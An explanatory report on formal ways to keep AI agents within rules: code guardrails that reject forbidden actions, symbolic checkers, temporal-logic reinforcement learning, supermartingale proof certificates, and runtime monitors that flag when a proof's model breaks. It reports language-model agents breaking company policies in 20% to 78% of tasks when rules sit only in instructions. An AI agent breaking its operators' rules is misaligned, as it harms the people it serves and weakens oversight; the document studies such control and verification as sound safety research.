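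Many software agents work under rules that a company has already written. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies symbolic guardrails, which are ordinary code that checks an agent's action before it takes effect. For example, an airline may forbid its customer service agent to cancel a flight the passenger has already taken. The developer can put this rule in the agent's instructions, which the agent may not follow, or can make the booking system reject the cancellation.

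The researchers went through three benchmarks for agents with specialised jobs and found that code could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements. A simple check was enough for 95% of those. When the rules were only in the instructions, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. The guardrails eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One likely reason is that a rejected action comes with an error message, so the agent can try something else.

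A better language model also reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. On one of the three benchmarks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

This is good evidence for the PDDL project's basic idea that a separate program should enforce the rules, but it applies mostly to narrow jobs with clear policies. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 85% contained no requirements precise enough to verify. Some require the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word, so neither a guardrail nor a planner can enforce the rule.

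Nguyen's *VerAct* tested a similar division of labour, in which a language model proposes actions and a symbolic program checks them. Across 28,080 trial runs with four language models, the system completed 80.1% of tasks without breaking a constraint. When the language models had to check their own actions, performance fell by 41%, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic mistakes.

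Guardrails are easier to build than the PDDL method because an engineer writes each check once and the agent doesn't need a full model of its surroundings. However, a simple guardrail checks one action at a time. It could stop the hospital robot from re-entering a clean ward, but the robot might still take a route that cuts it off from a ward it hasn't cleaned. A planner would search for a complete route before the robot moved.

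## Proof certificates for reinforcement learning

The ARIA grant that absorbed SafePlanBench is titled "SafePlanBench & Logically Constrained Reinforcement Learning". Logically constrained reinforcement learning is a way of training a program to follow a temporal logic specification, and Oxford researchers had worked on it for years before Martinez Suñé arrived. His 2026 paper with Abate and others deals with the next step, proving that the trained program follows the specification.

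### ARIA's opportunity seed

The grant is an "opportunity seed", which ARIA gives to individual projects outside its large programmes. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 seeds in this field, with budgets of up to £500,000, but not how much each received. The first call for proposals, ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), offered at least £10,000 per project and limited projects to two years. ARIA expected most to cost well under the maximum budget. Recipients must release their results and software openly.

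ARIA argues that this field deserves funding because powerful AI systems may exploit situations that no human has experienced or understood. It expects ordinary testing to be too unreliable to certify such systems, and sees mathematical proof as a neglected alternative.

The 2026 paper probably had funding besides the seed, since its acknowledgements list two ARIA project codes and a research council grant. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Abate and Mirco Giacobbe also have their own projects in the programme of that name. Giacobbe's is called "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic".

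### Turning a specification into rewards

Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase reward.

Somebody has to choose the rewards, and a careless choice can teach the wrong behaviour. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, derive them from an LTL specification instead. Suppose a cleaning robot must keep returning to its charger and never enter the stairwell:

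GF charger ∧ G ¬stairwell

Software translates this formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress. Here it has three states: "charging" when the robot is at the charger, "waiting" when the robot is elsewhere, and "failed" permanently once the robot has entered the stairwell. The automaton accepts runs that visit "charging" infinitely often. The robot therefore gets a reward each time the automaton reaches "charging", and can never get another once it has entered the stairwell.

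The policy takes both the automaton's state and the robot's position as input. This matters for a task such as "fetch the key, then go to the door", where the right move from the hallway depends on whether the robot already has the key. The algorithm only has to update the automaton after each step, so it doesn't need the MDP's probabilities.

To satisfy a specification such as "eventually stay in the kitchen for ever", the robot must at some point enter the kitchen for the last time. The automaton can't identify that visit from past events alone. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) therefore gives the policy an extra action that in effect commits it to staying from then on.

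For MDPs with finitely many states, Hasanbeig and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges to a policy that maximizes the probability of meeting the specification. For continuous states, such as a drone's exact position, they used neural networks and had only experimental evidence that the method worked. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate later released the method as a software tool, *LCRL* (2022).

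### Why a trained policy can still fail

Convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, and real training stops. Suppose the cleaning robot has two routes to its charger. The shorter one passes the stairwell, and on each trip the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in. If it takes that route 1,000 times in training, it has a 90% chance of never falling. In that case, it learns to prefer the shorter route, which brings rewards sooner. But the specification covers an endless series of trips, over which the robot will eventually fall with probability 1, so the learned policy satisfies the specification with probability 0.

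More training would reveal this particular danger, but for any number of training trips, there is a risk small enough to miss. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves the general result that no finite amount of experience can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for specifications that depend on the whole infinite run. A guarantee is possible for a time-limited requirement such as "avoid the stairwell for the next 100 steps", because a danger too rare to show up in training is also unlikely to matter in 100 steps.

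Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi report in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* that existing methods for learning LTL tasks perform poorly in complex, continuous environments.

If the MDP is finite and its probabilities are known, a model checker can calculate how likely a trained policy is to succeed. A continuous system has too many states to list one by one, so the alternative is a proof that covers all of them together.

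### Supermartingale certificates

The word "martingale" comes from gambling. In a fair game, a player's fortune is a martingale because its expected value after the next round equals its current value. If the expected value is the same or lower, the fortune is a supermartingale.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of this, with a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and stops at distance 1. Each step takes it forwards by 0.01 with probability 3/4, or backwards by 0.01 with probability 1/4, so the distance falls by 0.005 on average. The distance can't go on falling for ever because it can't become negative. The robot must therefore arrive with probability 1, after 1,800 steps on average. The proof needs only the average effect of a single step, so nobody has to examine the robot's possible journeys.

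LTL specifications can require more than reaching a target. Abate and colleagues express them with Streett pairs. A Streett pair (A, B) consists of two sets of states and requires any run that visits A infinitely often to visit B infinitely often too. For example, if a lift must eventually open its door after every call, A contains the states in which somebody is waiting and B contains those in which nobody is. If B is empty, the run may visit A only finitely many times. A specification can need several pairs, each with its own certificate.

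The certificate for a pair is a function W that gives every state a number of at least 0. It comes with a set of states I, the supporting invariant, and a fixed number ε greater than 0. They must meet these conditions:

- The system starts in I and, under the policy, never leaves it.
- From a state in A but not in B, the expected value of W after one step is at most W − ε.
- From a state in neither A nor B, the expected value of W after one step is at most W.

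W works like a budget. Each visit to A outside B uses up at least ε on average, and only a visit to B can refill it, with no limit on the amount. Because W can't fall below 0, the system can't keep visiting A forever without returning to B, so the specification holds with probability 1.

Abate, Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy had published this kind of certificate in 2024. W was hard to find because the existing methods required solving large constrained optimisation problems and worked poorly with large or continuous state spaces.

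### A certificate from the value function

The 2026 paper's main idea is that reinforcement learning already computes a suitable function. The value function V gives the expected discounted reward from each state under a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

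In one of the paper's two reward designs, the policy earns 1 in every state of a goal set and 0 elsewhere. The goal set contains B, together with all states from which the policy will never visit A or B again. That second part is an absorbing set, because the system can't leave it. The largest possible value of V is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). The certificate is the shortfall from this maximum:

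W(s) = 1/(1−γ) − V(s)

W is never negative. Outside the goal set, the policy earns no reward, so V(s) is γ times the expected value of V one step later. That expected value is therefore V(s)/γ, which is larger than V(s) because the reward is one step closer and so is discounted less. As V rises in expectation, W falls by the same amount.

W falls in states that are in A but not in B, because these are always outside the goal set. It must fall by at least some fixed ε, however far away the goal is. Abate and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the policy reaches the goal set from such states within a fixed number of steps H on average, which gives ε = (1−γ)γ^(H−1). In the absorbing set, the policy earns 1 at every step, so V is at its maximum and W stays at 0. After a state in B, V may drop and W may rise, which the conditions allow.

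The theorem assumes that the policy already satisfies the specification with probability 1. It can't turn a bad policy into a good one.

### An example with infinitely many states

The paper applies this to a system with one changing quantity x, which starts at 100 and follows the rule

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + noise

where the noise is a random number between −0.1 and 0.1. The specification is (x ≥ −1) U G(−1 ≤ x ≤ 1), so x must settle between −1 and 1 for good and must not drop below −1 before then. B is empty, and A contains the states in which x hasn't settled or has already broken the rule.

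Seven halvings take 100 down to about 0.78. The accumulated noise is never more than 0.2, so x always needs exactly seven steps. From then on, halving keeps it well inside the limits. With γ = 0.99, the maximum of V is 100, and W is 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) when n steps remain:

| Steps taken | x without noise | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.79 |
| 1 | 50 | 5.85 |
| 2 | 25 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 3.94 |
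| 4 | 6.25 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 3.13 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0 |

The first fall, 0.94, is the smallest, so it can serve as ε. The supporting invariant is the range from −0.2 to 100 before x settles and from −0.2 to 0.9 afterwards. Abate and colleagues supplied this invariant by hand, and their method doesn't find one automatically. Finding one is easy for a system with one variable and a simple rule, but it may be one of the hardest parts of the proof for a robot with dozens of continuous variables.

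### Using penalties instead

To set the rewards in this example, the researchers had to know where x would stay for ever, which is close to what they wanted to prove. This problem does not arise if the specification only requires the system to keep returning to a target. B is then the target, every state belongs to A, and there are no further absorbing sets to find. Policies trained with the Oxford method have specifications of this form, because the extra "commitment" actions simplify the automaton. For other policies, finding the absorbing sets is usually unrealistic.

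The paper's other reward design needs no absorbing sets. It penalises each step in A outside B, rewards each step in B, and gives 0 elsewhere. The discount applies only at steps with a penalty or a reward. Everywhere else, waiting does not change V, so W stays constant on average, as the conditions require.

In the example with x, each step before settling now has a reward of −1. The paper uses a reward of 10 for B, although B is empty here, and W becomes 1,000 − V. W starts at 1,006.79 and decreases at each of the same seven steps as before, reaching 1,000.

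When B isn't empty, the reward for visiting it must be large enough to make up for the penalties on the way. The minimum depends on H, which in this design is a limit on the expected number of penalised steps before the next visit to B. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1, the reward must be at least 8.4 for H = 7 and about 176 for H = 100. A user who doesn't know H has to guess a high value.

Learning may also be harder. With ordinary discounting, each update in a standard algorithm shrinks the error in V by at least the factor γ, so the estimates converge. When some states have no discount, the error shrinks only over several updates. Abate and colleagues leave open how much this matters in practice.

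### The grid experiment

The researchers tested both designs on a 20 by 20 grid with walls, holes (h) and five marked zones (a to e). An agent can stay put or try to move in one of four directions. A move goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. They calculated the value functions exactly by solving a system of linear equations, and checked the certificate conditions in every state the policy could reach. They used the model checker PRISM to calculate independently how often each policy succeeds.

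| Specification | Meaning | Success rate of the violating policy |
|---|---|---|
| F b | reach b | 17.6% |
| F b ∧ G ¬h | reach b and avoid holes | 45.3% |
| FG e ∧ G ¬h | end up staying in e and avoid holes | 10.5% |
| GF b | keep returning to b | 21.7% |
| GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬h | keep returning to a and b and avoid holes | 83.3% |
| GF (a ∨ b) → FG ¬e | if it keeps returning to a or b, eventually stop visiting e | 2.1% |
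| F (c ∧ F (d ∧ GF a ∧ GF b)) ∧ G ¬h | visit c, then d, then keep returning to a and b, and avoid holes | 7.7% |
| GF a → GF (b ∨ c) | if it keeps returning to a, keep returning to b or c | 7.4% |

All eight satisfying policies received valid certificates, and all eight violating policies failed the check. The policy with a success rate of 83.3% shows why a proof is useful, since somebody who watched ten of its runs would have a 16% chance of seeing only successes.

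But if the theorems are right and the code has no mistakes, the results could not have been different, because a function that passed the check for a violating policy would prove that the policy succeeds with probability 1. The experiment is a good test of the mathematics and the code, but it doesn't show that the method is practical. The grid is finite and its probabilities are known, so PRISM could already answer the question without a certificate. The experiment also didn't use a learning algorithm to estimate the value functions, a step that would introduce errors.

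### Checking an estimated certificate

A certificate can be valid even if V contains errors, because the proof depends only on the conditions. If W, I and ε meet these conditions in every state of I, the policy satisfies the specification, whether W came from exact equations, a neural network or a guess. The theorems' assumptions about the policy explain why the value function should meet the conditions, but nobody has to verify those assumptions once it does.

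Suppose a learning algorithm estimates W in the example with x, with errors of at most 0.1. Before x settles, the exact W falls by at least 0.94 per step. The errors at the start and end of a step can reduce this by at most 0.2 in total, so the estimate still falls by at least 0.74. After x settles, the exact W is always 0 and the conditions allow no rise, so even a tiny error can make the check fail. An engineer can set the estimate to 0 there and check again. The repaired function differs from the learned one but is a valid certificate.

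In the abstract of a talk, *The Treachery of Certificates*, Neustroev (2026) writes that certificates are hard to find but easy to check, which is why researchers use neural networks to search for them. Checking is less easy when there are infinitely many states, because sampling even a million of them isn't a proof. The checker needs a solver or another method that covers every state. Researchers already train neural certificates for simpler properties, such as reaching a target while avoiding danger, but in May 2026 Abate and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet learned certificates from data for the full range of specifications that LTL can express.

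A failed check is harder to interpret. The policy may be bad, the estimate of V may be too rough, or the choice of I may be wrong. A good policy may also have no certificate of this kind. For example, a counter that goes up or down by 1 with equal probability returns to 0 again and again with probability 1, but the average wait is infinite, so no W can fall by a fixed ε at every step. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) develops more general certificates to cover such cases for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

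### When the model is wrong

A valid certificate applies only to the MDP used in the proof. In the example of the robot moving towards a target, Giacobbe and colleagues add a slope between distances 7 and 3 that the model doesn't include. If the robot slips backwards half the time there, it makes no progress on average and the certificate is no longer valid. Watching for a violation wouldn't help because, as with the lift door, the robot might still arrive later.

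Their solution, published in October 2026 without Martinez Suñé, is a program that monitors the certificate itself. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that the robot will slip more often than the model allows. With one possible stake, a slip multiplies the money by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, as the model predicts, the average factor is 1. The money then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so setting the alarm at 100 makes false alarms rare. If the robot slips half the time, the money typically reaches 100 after about 60 steps.

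In experiments, the monitors detected violations caused by changes in the environment. They were better at finding local problems, such as a single slope, when they gave more weight to recent observations and nearby states. An alarm warns the operator that the proof no longer applies, but it doesn't make the robot safe.

Martinez Suñé reported on Manifund that the 2026 paper on value functions was accepted at the Symposium on AI Verification. According to DMANET's *2nd CfP* (2026), the symposium was due to take place in Lisbon in July 2026. The paper leaves neural networks and continuous environments to future work. By early December 2026, he did not appear to have published a paper on either topic or on the planned extension to LLM agents.

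LLM agents will probably be much harder to certify. A certificate for one would need a model of how the language model chooses its actions and how users and websites respond, including the probabilities or at least reliable limits on them. The robot tasks in SafePlanBench would be easier to start with, because their states and actions are already written down.
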